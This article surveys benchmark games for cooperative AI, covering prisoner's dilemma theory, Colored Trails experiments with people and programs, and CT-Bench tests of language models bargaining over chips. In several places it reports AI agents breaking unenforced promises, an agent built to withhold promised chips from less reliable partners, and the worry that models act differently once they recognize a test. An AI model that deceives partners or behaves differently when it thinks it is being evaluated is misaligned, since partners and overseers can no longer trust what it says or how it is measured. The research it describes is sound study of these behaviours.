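# Benchmark games for cooperative AI: Colored Trails, Cicero and what they show about emergent cooperation

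## What a game can show about cooperation

Researchers use benchmark games for cooperative AI to measure whether artificial agents work together when doing so benefits them. The word "game" is used as in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Such a game has players, a set of moves open to each, and a payoff to every player for each combination of moves. Some benchmarks are games people already played for pleasure, such as the board game Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi. Researchers designed others as test beds, including Colored Trails, in which players trade colored chips to cross a board. Depending on the experiment, the players are all programs or a mix of programs and people.

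Cooperation became a research program of its own within AI around 2020. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) pointed out that many of AI's most famous multi-agent results (backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker, StarCraft) came from games of pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A program can become unbeatable at Go without ever having a chance to cooperate. A rough keyword count showed the same tilt in the literature, with work on conflicting interests receiving 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. Iyad Rahwan, a professor at MIT, similarly argued in MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker* that most human interaction is not zero-sum and that ambitious AI researchers had a blind spot there.

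The program Dafoe and colleagues proposed covers four abilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions. They distinguished it from AI alignment, the effort to make a machine's goals match its owner's. Cooperative AI takes the parties' preferences as given and studies whether parties who want different things can still find outcomes that benefit both. Dafoe and five co-authors followed with a 2021 comment in *Nature*, which argued that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). Language models, which learn from text rather than from cooperation games, have since made that claim testable. A $15 million grant established the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that funds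 such work, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. The foundation itself warns that understanding other agents also helps in deceiving them.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Games of pure conflict are well known but uncommon. If two players have two moves each and only the ranking of outcomes counts, there are 144 distinct games, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Common-payoff games are the opposite extreme from pure-conflict games such as chess. All players receive the same score, so they can fail only by coordinating badly. Mixed-motive games fall between these extremes, with players' interests partly agreeing and partly conflicting.

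The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known mixed-motive game. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the table, Row's payoff comes first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row does better by defecting either way, and the same holds for Column, so two self-interested players end with 1 each when both could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone, because whoever switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Moving to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off,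 but neither player can make that move alone. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by defecting but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

Ordinary trade can have the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example in which Bill has a blue cap but prefers red, and Rose has a red cap but prefers blue. Both would rather have two caps than one of either color. Each therefore does best by keeping their own cap and hoping to receive the other, and without some further mechanism, the trade they both want does not happen.

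Repetition is one such device. Let δ be the probability of another round after the current one, and suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. A player who keeps cooperating expects 3/(1−δ) points in total. A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1−δ) + δ, that is, when δ is at least one half. At δ = 0.9, cooperating yields 30 points and defecting yields 14, while at δ = 0.2 the totals are 3.75 and 5.25.

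The calculation fails if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both defect there. Nothing done in the second-to-last round can then affect the last, so both defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of mechanisms that sustain cooperation among language models, therefore treats an unknown ending as crucial. People do not follow this backward reasoning very closely. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. Commenting on a draft of the results, the mathematician John Nash said that human players cannot reason backward through a hundred moves.

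Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, even when the players don't know when the game will end. The best reply to someone who always defects is still to defect, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game. Dafoe and colleagues regard moving from mutual defection to the cooperative equilibrium as harder than staying in the cooperative one, because players who have never experienced it must either imagine it together or find it by chance.

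### Players that learn

These games have two main kinds of artificial player. A reinforcement-learning agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that brought more reward. A language-model agent is a neural network trained on text to produce text. Researchers describe the game to it in words, the model writes its messages and moves, and a program carries out the moves. The model may never have trained on that game.

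Reinforcement learners often train in self-play, against or alongside copies of themselves. An experiment in which copies of one language model fill every role is also self-play, though only at the testing stage. In cross-play, an agent meets partners that were trained or built separately. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows how much self-play and cross-play scores can differ, using a simple common-payoff game. Two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers, and both score if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the 1-point levers and score a perfect 1. But the nine levers are interchangeable, so agents from separate training runs have no reason to settle on the same one. An agent that picks among them at random matches a stranger one time in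 nine, for an average score of about 0.11. Two strangers who both thought about this would pull the 0.9 lever. Agents trained in self-play never settle on it, because it is the worst lever within a single training run.

This is also the technical reason why chess and Go did not settle the matter. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so a player can use one from any equilibrium without losing anything, whatever the opponent has learned. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, which introduced the Diplomacy program Cicero, add that certain self-play algorithms will in theory solve any finite game of this sort, given enough computing power. When cooperation matters, this guarantee no longer holds even with infinite computing power, because self-play may converge on behavior that human partners can't understand.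 They had seen this with a self-play algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy without dialogue but did poorly in games with several people.

### Promises and contracts

In a common-payoff game, players can usually solve a coordination problem by talking. In the problem above, one player only has to say "I'll pull the third lever." In mixed-motive games, whether talking helps depends on the payoffs. Game theorists call messages and promises "cheap talk" when they are not binding and do not directly affect payoffs. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of language models in a conquest game, stresses that such talk can still influence outcomes, even among perfectly rational players.

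Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with the stag hunt. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 1 each, a hunter who goes for it alone gets −1.2, and anyone who hunts hare gets 0. Hunting stag is therefore worthwhile only for a hunter who is at least 55% sure that the partner will do the same. Saying "stag" can give the partner that confidence, because a speaker who is believed does best by hunting stag. In theory, a promise to cooperate is worthless in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains from the other's cooperation regardless of what they plan to do themselves, so honest and dishonest players make the same promise.

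People are more trusting, and more trustworthy, than this analysis suggests. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma of unknown length with a language-model chatbot. A single exchange of messages before play raised cooperation from 49% to 84%. Players almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out threats to punish only about half the time. Because the game was repeated, talk could have worked as it does in the stag hunt, by helping both sides coordinate on the better equilibrium. The paper leans toward another explanation, that people feel bound by what they have said, even to a machine.

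Unlike a promise, a contract is enforced by the game itself. Suppose both players in the table above sign an agreement under which a lone defector must hand 3 points to the player who cooperated. Cooperating now yields 3 points whatever the other player does, while defecting yields 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so cooperating is always the better move. But both players have to sign. *CoopEval* cites a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that side payments which each player offers unilaterally do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The difficulty thus moves to an earlier stage, when the players must agree on terms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which uses a colored-chip game, has language models negotiate these terms before anyone moves or trades.

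### Five sources of cooperative behavior

Suppose an artificial player cooperates. The move looks the same whatever lies behind it, and there are at least five candidates.

One possible explanation for cooperation is imitation of human data. Language models learn from text in which people share, haggle and keep their word, and in which the prisoner's dilemma is a stock example. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with earlier experiments in which people cooperated 20% to 50% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. No model fell within that range, as each was either far more cooperative or entirely uncooperative. A simple trial-and-error learning rule that used no human text cooperated in 42% of rounds of the repeated game. A humanlike cooperation rate is therefore poor evidence of imitation, though a model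 with an unhumanlike rate may still have learned its behaviour from people and then exaggerated it.

Cooperation can also come from training for reward, and it matters whose reward is used. An agent that trains on its own score and ends up cooperating has learned that cooperation raises that score. If the designers instead give every agent the joint reward, the sum of all players' scores, they turn a mixed-motive game into a common-payoff one and have largely built in the cooperation that follows. Chat models are harder to classify because their developers train them to be helpful assistants. *Cooperate to Compete* notes the tension between that disposition and the demands of competitive play. A model may share its chips because it was trained to be helpful.

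Cooperation can also come from instruction, when the model is prompted to cooperate or to maximize the group's total, and from enforcement, when the rules punish defection or make it impossible. The remaining source is the player's reasoning about its own interest, such as comparing 30 points with 14. Reasoning does not always lead to cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues cite evidence that people contribute more to a common pot under time pressure than when they have time to think. In *CollabSim* (2026), a set of group tasks for language models, agents in an investment game could put money into a group pot or into a private option that reliably doubled their money. In one failed run, they discussed the choice, understood one another, and agreed to invest privately.

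Emergent cooperation is cooperative behavior that nobody directly programmed, instructed or enforced. It arises from learning, such as when agents learn from their own individual rewards, or from the players' own reasoning. Obeying a prompt or keeping a contract that the game enforces doesn't count, although deciding to propose or sign the contract may. Cooperation learned by imitating people is a doubtful case, because no programmer wrote it in but it first emerged among people. It seems best to call it emergent only in a weak sense, and to require more evidence before concluding that artificial agents find cooperation for themselves. The field often uses the term more loosely. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, applies "emergent" to volunteering, conformity and sabotage among agents working within explicit roles and workflows, because no one explicitly programmed those behaviors.

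### Unwilling or unable

Low scores are also ambiguous, because an agent may fail to cooperate either because it is unwilling or because it cannot play well enough. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* distinguishes capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. The investment game in *CollabSim* shows unwillingness, whereas in its Shape Factory task the agents often could not form a plan for the whole group. *CooperBench* (2026), which has coding agents work together, traces its failures to gaps in ability: the agents leave out key information, break promises, and misjudge what their partners are doing. A broken promise might be a betrayal in a negotiation game, but between agents writing software together it is more likely a mistake.

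Better incentives do not help an agent that cannot follow the game, and clearer instructions may do little for one that understands it and prefers to defect, so it is useful to know which failure has occurred. The final score rarely shows this, but an experiment can be designed to find out. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) did so in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* by automating one side of the exchange between agents.

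A model can also score well on cooperation because it is incompetent. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli warns that a model with little grasp of strategy may cooperate only because it has not worked out that defecting would benefit it, and that this could falsely reassure developers. Tilli doubts that more rounds of the prisoner's dilemma will help much, because models react strongly to a game's wording, have probably encountered the classic games in training, and may behave differently when they recognize a test. Tilli would rather measure traits such as trustworthiness one at a time, across many tasks, and use whole games to check whether the traits predict the outcomes. The concern about strategic incompetence rests on work from 2024 and should fade as models improve, but test recognition will probably remain a problem, since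 more capable models are, if anything, better able to notice that they are playing a textbook game.

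## Colored Trails with people and programs

Colored Trails is played on a rectangular board of colored squares. Each player has a piece on the board and a set of chips in the same colors, and at least one square is a goal. To move onto a neighboring square, a player hands in a chip of that square's color. If a player's route crosses a purple square and they have no purple chip, they must find another route or get the chip from someone else, so most of the game is bargaining. Barbara Grosz of Harvard and Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University designed the game to study groups in which people and programs have to deal with one another.

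Almost everything else is adjustable. In *Colored Trails*, Gal, Grosz and colleagues write that players can send messages to propose an exchange, commit to one, take back a commitment, or ask for or suggest a path. Sending chips is a separate action. If the experimenter makes agreements binding, the game carries out the trade. Otherwise each player decides whether to send the promised chips. The experimenter also chooses the scoring rule, which usually gives a large bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for each square by which the player falls short, and a few points for each unspent chip. Because unspent chips earn points, giving one away lowers the player's score slightly even if the player has no other use for it.

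The designers of Colored Trails wanted a game more lifelike than a payoff table but simpler than a full simulation. Chips stand for skills or equipment, and a path across the board stands for a task made up of smaller tasks. Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2010), in *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks*, give the example of fire dispatchers who have to share engines and ladders. CT-Bench, the version for language models in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, uses the same core rules.

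### Depending on others' chips and on their scores

The first large experiment dates from 2004. Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, in *The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making*, separated two ways in which players can depend on each other. Task dependence arises when a player lacks chips needed to reach the goal and other players have them. Reward dependence arises when a player's score depends partly on how well the others do. They controlled it with a single weight, w:

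score of player i = base score of i + w × (sum of the other players' base scores) / (N − 1)

The base score is what the player earns alone, and N is the number of players. The formula adds w times the other players' average base score to the player's own. Suppose a player has a base score of 160 and the other three average 150. The player's final score is 160 with w = 0, 175 with w = 0.1, and 295 with w = 0.9. At w = 3, well above the values used in the experiments, everyone in a four-player game would receive the joint reward, making it a common-payoff game.

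Game theory predicts that no chips will change hands when w = 0 and nobody enforces agreements. In the 2004 version, players talked and chose which chips to send, and the game delivered all the chips at once when the talking ended. A player therefore did best by keeping every chip, whatever the others had decided to send. Adding rounds does not help if everyone knows which is the last, because the backward reasoning from the repeated prisoner's dilemma applies again. The prediction holds whether or not players can see each other's chips.

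### Students against their own programs

In one Colored Trails experiment, 208 computer science students at Bar-Ilan played 143 four-player games on a 6×6 board with five colors and one shared goal. They could communicate only through a restricted negotiation language and did not know who the other players were. They were told to maximize their own score and not to try to beat the others. On one board, all four players needed a chip from someone else. On the other, one player could reach the goal unaided, and each of the other three needed a chip that only this player could supply.

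The researchers also asked 23 teams of students from the same population to write programs to play the game, and 11 teams produced a usable one. For comparison, the researchers built three agents. The low-cooperative agent never gave chips away. The medium one traded but tried to get more chips than it gave. The highly cooperative one granted almost every request, and when it needed a chip, it offered two in return.

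The table gives average scores when w = 0 and players could not see each other's chips. Each group of programs consisted of four copies of the same agent.

| Group | All dependent: score | All dependent: players reaching goal | One self-sufficient: score | One self-sufficient: players reaching goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 161 | 2.5 | 142 | 2.4 |
| Student-written agents | 95 | 1.2 | 70 | 1.1 |
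| Low-cooperative agents | 36 | 0 | 72 | 1 |
| Medium-cooperative agents | 137 | 2 | 73 | 1 |
| Highly cooperative agents | 237 | 4 | 223 | 4 |

The self-sufficient role is the best measure of willingness to help, because that player needs nothing from anyone. In this role, 81% of the student-written agents neither sent nor received a chip, compared with 11% of people. Most people (81%) both gave and received chips. They took a risk, since they had to send chips before knowing whether they would get any back. None of the student-written agents in this role gave a chip without getting one in return.

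Grosz and colleagues conclude that people scored higher than the student-written programs because they were more helpful, and that people write programs more selfish than themselves. The evidence only partly supports the first claim. The programs sent more messages than people did and about as many chips on average, but many of the chips may have been useless to the players who received them. A player who badly needed one chip might offer several others for it, which would raise the count without helping anyone else reach the goal. Fewer than half the teams produced a usable program, so poor programming may explain some of what looks like selfishness. Trouble with navigation is an unlikely cause, because the programs had the same path-finding tool as the people.

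The effect of reward dependence is also hard to explain by incentives alone. On the board where everyone needed help, the weight was 0.1, so each point that another player gained was worth a thirtieth of a point to the helper. Yet with reward dependence, average base scores rose from 161 to 177 when chips were hidden and from 156 to 200 when they were visible. On the other board the weight was 0.9, and base scores rose from 142 to 159 with hidden chips and did not rise with visible ones. The boards differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people responded more to being told that their scores were linked than to the size of the link. By contrast, the agents written by the eleven teams of programmers whose scoring rule included the weight did not differ significantly from those of the other twelve teams.

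Four generous agents playing together have nobody to exploit them, so the researchers tested that risk by putting three of their own agents in a game with one student-written agent. On the board where everyone needed help, the highly cooperative agents' average fell from 237 to 193, while the student-written agents' average rose from 95 to 151. On the board with a self-sufficient player, the highly cooperative agents' average fell from 223 to 169, while the student-written agents' average rose from 70 to 198, overtaking them. Medium-cooperative agents' averages hardly fell.

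Alongside three highly cooperative agents, a fourth of the same kind scored 237 or 223, depending on the board, while a student-written agent in the fourth seat scored 151 or 198. The highly cooperative agent was therefore the better choice for this group. But this was a weak test of whether an agent could gain by exploiting cooperative partners, since some of the student-written agents may simply have played badly. Putting the low-cooperative agent in the fourth seat would have been a better test, but the researchers did not report doing so.

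None of the programs' cooperation was emergent, because the researchers had hand-coded their generosity, whereas the people chose to cooperate. The experiment supports the conclusions that sharing benefits players in this game when enough of them do it, and that computer science students in 2004 did not think to program it.

### The same choices as tiles and as a table

Behavioral economists usually present choices as a list of payoffs, whereas Colored Trails presents them on a board, which might itself have made people more generous. *The Influence of Task Contexts on the Decision-making of Humans and Computers* (Gal, Grosz and colleagues, 2007) first reported an experiment that tested this with 32 people, and the 2010 paper returned to it. Half played a two-player Colored Trails game on a 4×4 board. The other half faced the same decisions as a table in which each cell gave the proposer's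 and the responder's payoff from one possible trade.

In this version, one player, the proposer, makes a single offer, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. The players do not need to trust each other because the game enforces any accepted trade. After the trade, it moves both pieces as close to the goal as their chips allow. If the responder rejects the offer, both players keep their original chips and get whatever score those chips can earn. In equilibrium, the responder accepts any trade that improves their score, however slightly, so the proposer offers whichever of these trades is best for the proposer.

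Over 96 matched rounds, proposers made this equilibrium offer 13 times in the tile game and 57 times with the table. Their offers in the tile game were worth an average of 82 points to themselves and 48 to the responder. With the table, the averages were 98 and 36, close to the equilibrium averages of 100 and 37. In the tile game, 51 offers favored the responder and 26 favored the proposer. With the table, 24 favored the responder and 60 favored the proposer.

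One explanation is that people with the table could see exactly what each offer was worth. To test this, the researchers ran the tile game again with the payoffs on display, and reported no significant difference from the original tile game. But the test result given for this claim in the 2010 paper (t = 2.34, p < 0.05) would normally indicate a significant difference, and the 2007 report gives no statistic, so the check is less convincing. Another possibility is that the tile game was harder, and people missed the selfish offers because they could not find them. To limit this, the researchers gave tile players a tool that listed paths to the goal for any set of chips, while table players could sort the offers by either player's gain. These aids reduced the difference in difficulty but may not have eliminated it.

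People also rarely follow the equilibrium as closely as the table group did. In the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses, most proposers offer half. Gal and colleagues suggest that the guaranteed fallback score made proposers less afraid of a refusal. That might explain why the table group was so selfish, but not why the tile group was less selfish, since both groups had the same fallback.

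The 2007 report also says that the tile setting improved people's combined performance, which seems doubtful. An accepted trade was worth 136 points to the two players together in the tile game and 126 with the table, a difference significant only at the 10% level. But the table group accepted more offers, 69 compared with 62, so its accepted trades were worth about 8,700 points in total, while the tile group's were worth about 8,400.

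The shift in offers is large, and although it comes from just 16 people in each condition, a second result supports it. The researchers trained a separate statistical model to predict proposers' offers in each setting. The models' average prediction errors (negative log-likelihood) were 0.14 and 0.22 on data from their own settings, but 1.2 on data from the other setting. A program that learned about people from payoff tables would therefore have predicted their chip trades poorly.

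### Predicting what people will accept

A proposer who plays the equilibrium assumes that the responder cares only about points. Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues (2004), in *Learning Social Preferences in Games*, replaced this assumption with a model learned from people's decisions in the same one-offer game. A player scores 100 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each leftover chip, and loses 10 for each square short of the goal.

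Suppose the proposer is three squares from the goal and the only usable route crosses red, purple and green. The proposer holds one red, one green and two cyan chips. Without a trade, the proposer can move one square and finish two squares short with three chips left, for 15 − 20 = −5 points. The responder is two squares away and can reach the goal without a trade, with two chips to spare, one of them purple, for 110 points. The proposer offers both cyan chips for the purple one. If the responder agrees, the proposer reaches the goal with no chips left and scores 100, and the responder finishes with three spare chips and scores 115.

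The model describes such an offer by four social factors, all from the responder's side:

| Factor | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual benefit | responder's gain from the trade | 115 − 110 = 5 |
| Aggregate benefit | both players' gains added together | 5 + 105 = 110 |
| Advantage of outcome | responder's final score minus proposer's | 115 − 100 = 15 |
| Advantage of trade | responder's gain minus proposer's gain | 5 − 105 = −100 |

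A purely self-interested responder looks only at the first row and accepts. Someone who minds the proposer gaining 21 times as much may refuse. The model multiplies each factor by a weight and adds the results to get a utility u. It then turns u into a probability with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

probability of acceptance = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

The probability is one half at u = 0, approaches 1 as u grows, and approaches 0 as u becomes very negative. The model therefore allows for people who are inconsistent or make mistakes, mostly when the decision is close.

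People also differ, so the model assumes several types of responder, each with its own weights. The researchers fitted the weights and the share of each type to 192 games played by 32 people. Two types were enough, since a third received almost no share of the population. Both types gave the most weight to aggregate benefit, at about 5, and weighted their own benefit at about 3. The type that made up 36% of responders also cared strongly about finishing ahead of the proposer (4.61) and hardly at all about who gained more from the trade (0.46). The other 64% cared little about finishing ahead (0.47) but considerably about who gained more (3.30).

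These weights apply to factors rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, so the points in the example must be rescaled before they go into the formula. Suppose they become 0, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.6. The first type then has a utility of about 2.2 and accepts with 90% probability, while the second has a utility close to 0 and accepts about half the time. Across both types, the chance of acceptance is about 65%, so the proposer's expected score from the offer is 0.65 × 100 + 0.35 × (−5), or about 63 points. The agent does this calculation for every possible trade and proposes the one with the highest expected score.

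Ten new people then took part in 21 rounds in which four kinds of proposer faced the same board. The proposers were the learning agent, humans, an agent that made equilibrium offers, and an agent that used the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the trade with the largest product of the two players' gains.

| Proposer | Total score | Accepted | Declined | No offer made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned social preferences | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
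| People | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The learning agent's lead over the two game-theoretic agents was significant at the 5% level, but its lead over people was significant only at the 10% level. In one game, the proposer would have scored 75 and the responder 150 without a trade. The equilibrium agent offered a trade that would have raised these scores to 180 and 160, but the responder turned down the 10-point gain. The learning agent and the human proposer both offered trades that gave each player 170, and the responders accepted.

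The learning agent's only aim was to raise its own score. It offered even splits when it expected people to insist on them, and asked for favors when it expected people to be generous. In another game, the responder would have scored 170 without a trade and the agent, as proposer, 45. The agent proposed a deal that gave the responder 150 and itself 70. It made four such requests, and people agreed every time, although the training data contained only one such favor. Nobody programmed the agent to share, but the researchers chose the four factors, and the concern for other players in its offers came from the people whose choices it had learned to predict.

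Later studies also mostly found that learning agents did better than equilibrium agents. Kraus's survey *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) covers a version of Colored Trails in which players could reveal private information before two rounds of bargaining. Equilibrium agents did worse than people, and an agent that learned how people respond did better than both. The equilibrium agents made generous offers in the first round, which gained them little, and very selfish ones in the last, which people mostly rejected. In a three-player contract game that Kraus also lists, however, an equilibrium agent significantly outperformed people in one of the roles.

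### Programs that keep promises selectively

Enforced trades remove the central uncertainty of the 2004 game, whether a partner will deliver. Gal and colleagues restored it in a 2010 paper with a two-player game in which players took turns proposing trades and could send all, some or none of the chips they had promised. Their agent tracked how helpful and reliable its partner had been and adjusted its behavior to match.

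Across 58 games with people, the agent averaged 143 points, compared with 136 for people playing each other, not a significant difference. When both players needed chips, the agent scored 163 points and reached the goal 90% of the time, compared with 131 points and 67% for people. The agent was also considerably more reliable, rating 0.81 to people's 0.49 on a measure that compares the score a partner was promised with the score the delivered chips made possible. Both ratings are far from the zero exchange that theory predicts when the last round is fixed, though it was not fixed in this game.

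The agent's designers limited its honesty according to how reliable its partner was. With a partner of middling reliability, it held back just enough chips to keep that partner from being able to finish alone. With an unreliable partner, it usually sent nothing. In one pair of games, two people made it the same offer of three chips for one. It accepted both times but delivered only to the person who had been more reliable.

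A related agent addressed the worry about exploitation in games between programs. It played 5,040 four-player games with two agents whose levels of cooperativeness were fixed and one student-written agent, and it treated each partner according to that partner's record. It averaged 171 points with cooperative agents and 143 with uncooperative ones, more than any of the others. The cooperative agents averaged 115 and the uncooperative ones 98. Treating partners selectively let the agent cooperate without being easy to exploit, and its partners did better when they cooperated with it. But the designers had again built in the reciprocity, having tuned the matching rule on other student-written agents beforehand.

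### Reinforcement learning with two proposers

With reinforcement learning, agents can learn their own strategies. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023, published at IJCAI in 2025), Li, Lanctot and colleagues trained agents on a three-player version of Colored Trails. Two proposers each make one offer to the same responder, who accepts one of them or neither. The responder sees everyone's chips. Each proposer sees the responder's chips but not the other proposer's, so it doesn't know what its rival can offer. A player's reward is the improvement in their own score, which counts 10 points for each chip and subtracts 25 for each square of distance from the goal.

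The training method, policy-space response oracles, builds a collection of strategies for each player, starting with one each, such as random play. The program simulates games between the collected strategies and records the average payoffs. A rule called a meta-strategy solver uses these payoffs to choose a mixture of strategies. Reinforcement learning then trains a new strategy for each player to do as well as possible against the other players' part of that mixture. The program adds the new strategies to the collection and repeats the cycle.

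The solver matters because it determines what kind of partners the agents learn to deal with. Earlier solvers mostly looked for some form of equilibrium. Li and colleagues added solvers based on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' expected gains over what they would get without a deal. If two players' gains total 60, the product is 900 when each gains 30, but 500 when one gains 50 and the other 10. Any Pareto improvement also raises the product, so none is possible at the maximum.

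The researchers compared the solvers by measuring how far the resulting play was from the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain without someone else losing. The best solver, a bargaining solver that chose strategies for all players jointly, came 3 points closer to the frontier than the next best. Bargaining solvers took five of the top six places. Distance from the frontier measures how much possible gain the players missed, but not how fairly they shared it, since an outcome on the frontier can still give one player nearly everything.

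These agents come closer to emergent cooperation than the earlier ones, because each learned from its own reward and nobody told it which trades to offer. But the designers chose a solver that favors mutually beneficial outcomes when it selects training partners, so the agents did not move toward the frontier entirely on their own.

The agents in this Colored Trails study played only with each other. For tests with people, the researchers used a different bargaining game, Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide books, hats and balls that they value differently. An agent trained only in self-play for its own reward earned the most, 6.5 points a game, but its human partners earned 5.9. The agent the researchers selected for fairness earned 6.0, and its partners earned 7.4. The two players' average of 6.7 was close to the 6.9 that people achieved with each other.

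## Language models trading colored chips

CT-Bench tests whether language models can bargain their way across a Colored Trails board when each plays for its own score. Tim Wyse and colleagues introduced it in 2026 in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top-left corner of a 4×4 board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. Those two corners are green, and the other 14 squares are split evenly between red and blue. Each player begins with 14 chips of its own color, two green chips and none of the other player's color.

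A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. A player who doesn't reach it scores nothing, whereas in the original game that player usually still scored points for unspent chips. The shortest route takes six moves and leaves 10 of the 16 chips, for a score of 70. The highest possible joint reward is therefore 140 on every board.

The researchers wanted to test bargaining rather than route-finding, so they gave each model the board, both players' chips, and a best route for each player with the chips it required. In the prompt, they described the model as a selfish agent that cares only about its own score and should cooperate only if it strictly benefits. A model that helps its partner for nothing in CT-Bench is therefore going against its instructions.

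### What a red chip is worth

There are 80 boards of three types. On the 20 independent boards, each player can reach the goal with their own chips. On the 20 mutually dependent boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other to reach it. On the 40 asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip.

On an asymmetric board where Red has a six-move route in its own color and Blue is one red chip short, Red scores 70 and Blue scores 0 without a trade. Under ordinary trading, chips change hands at once. If Blue gives one blue chip for one red chip, Blue finishes with 70 points, but Red still has 70, so it has no selfish reason to agree. If Blue gives two blue chips for the red one, both gain: Red ends with 11 chips and 75 points, and Blue with 9 chips and 65 points. Blue needs only four blue chips for its own route, so it could give ten for the red one and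 still finish, with 25 points to Red's 115.

The table applies CT-Bench's main measures to three of these outcomes, with Red's score first.

| Measure | No trade (70, 0) | One for one (70, 70) | Two for one (75, 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized joint reward: both scores added together, divided by 140 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient: the gap between the scores, divided by twice their sum | 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 |
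| Both players finished | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both players beat their baseline, the best score each could get alone | No | No | Yes |

The one-for-one trade maximizes joint reward even though Red gains nothing from it. A high joint reward can therefore mean either that the players found a deal that benefited both or that Red helped without gaining anything.

Two players who never cooperate still score about 1 on an independent board and 0.5 on an asymmetric one. They score 0 only on a mutually dependent board, so their average over all 80 boards is about 0.5. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from roughly 0.5, for no cooperation, to 1.

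### Promises to pay for a partner's moves

Most of the reported results come from a different mode, called Pay-for-Partner, in which a player promises to provide the chips for a certain number of the partner's later moves, such as one move onto a red square in return for one move onto a blue square. Nothing enforces the promise, so the player who made it decides whether to hand over the chip when the partner tries to make the move.

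Breaking a promise saves a chip worth 5 points, and a player who no longer needs help gains nothing by keeping a promise. The temptation is greatest when both squares next to the goal are the same color. The player who holds that color can make their last moves with their own chips, while the partner needs help just before the end. Players in this stronger position broke about 30% of their promises at those squares.

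Wyse and colleagues tested six models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, and Alibaba's Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B. In the main experiments, each model played a copy of itself once per board, except GPT-4.1, which played five times per board. Without contracts, the mean normalized joint reward was 0.77, about halfway between no cooperation and the best possible result. Players broke from 1% of their promises (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 94% (Qwen-3-30B). These figures count every failure to hand over promised chips, including any caused by a player running out.

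In the promise mode, no asymmetric board ended with both players above their baselines, whichever model was playing. This mode makes mutually beneficial deals harder to find. Blue can repay Red only by covering some of Red's moves, and Blue has no red chips. If Red stays on its all-red route, Blue can cover only the last move, onto the green goal, which just makes up for one red chip that Red spent on Blue. To come out ahead, Red must leave that route and cross blue squares using Blue's chips. Under ordinary trading, each extra blue chip Red receives adds 5 points to its score, and both players beat their baselines on 20% of asymmetric boards.

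The same zero changes how Llama 4 Maverick's result should be read. Maverick had the highest joint reward of the six models, at 0.97, and both of its players finished on 95% of the boards. They failed to do so on only four boards, so they must both have finished on at least 36 of the 40 asymmetric ones. Blue beats its baseline of 0 whenever it finishes, so Red can never have beaten its own. Maverick playing as Red therefore repeatedly helped Blue reach the goal without gaining from it, although its instructions were to cooperate only for a strict benefit.

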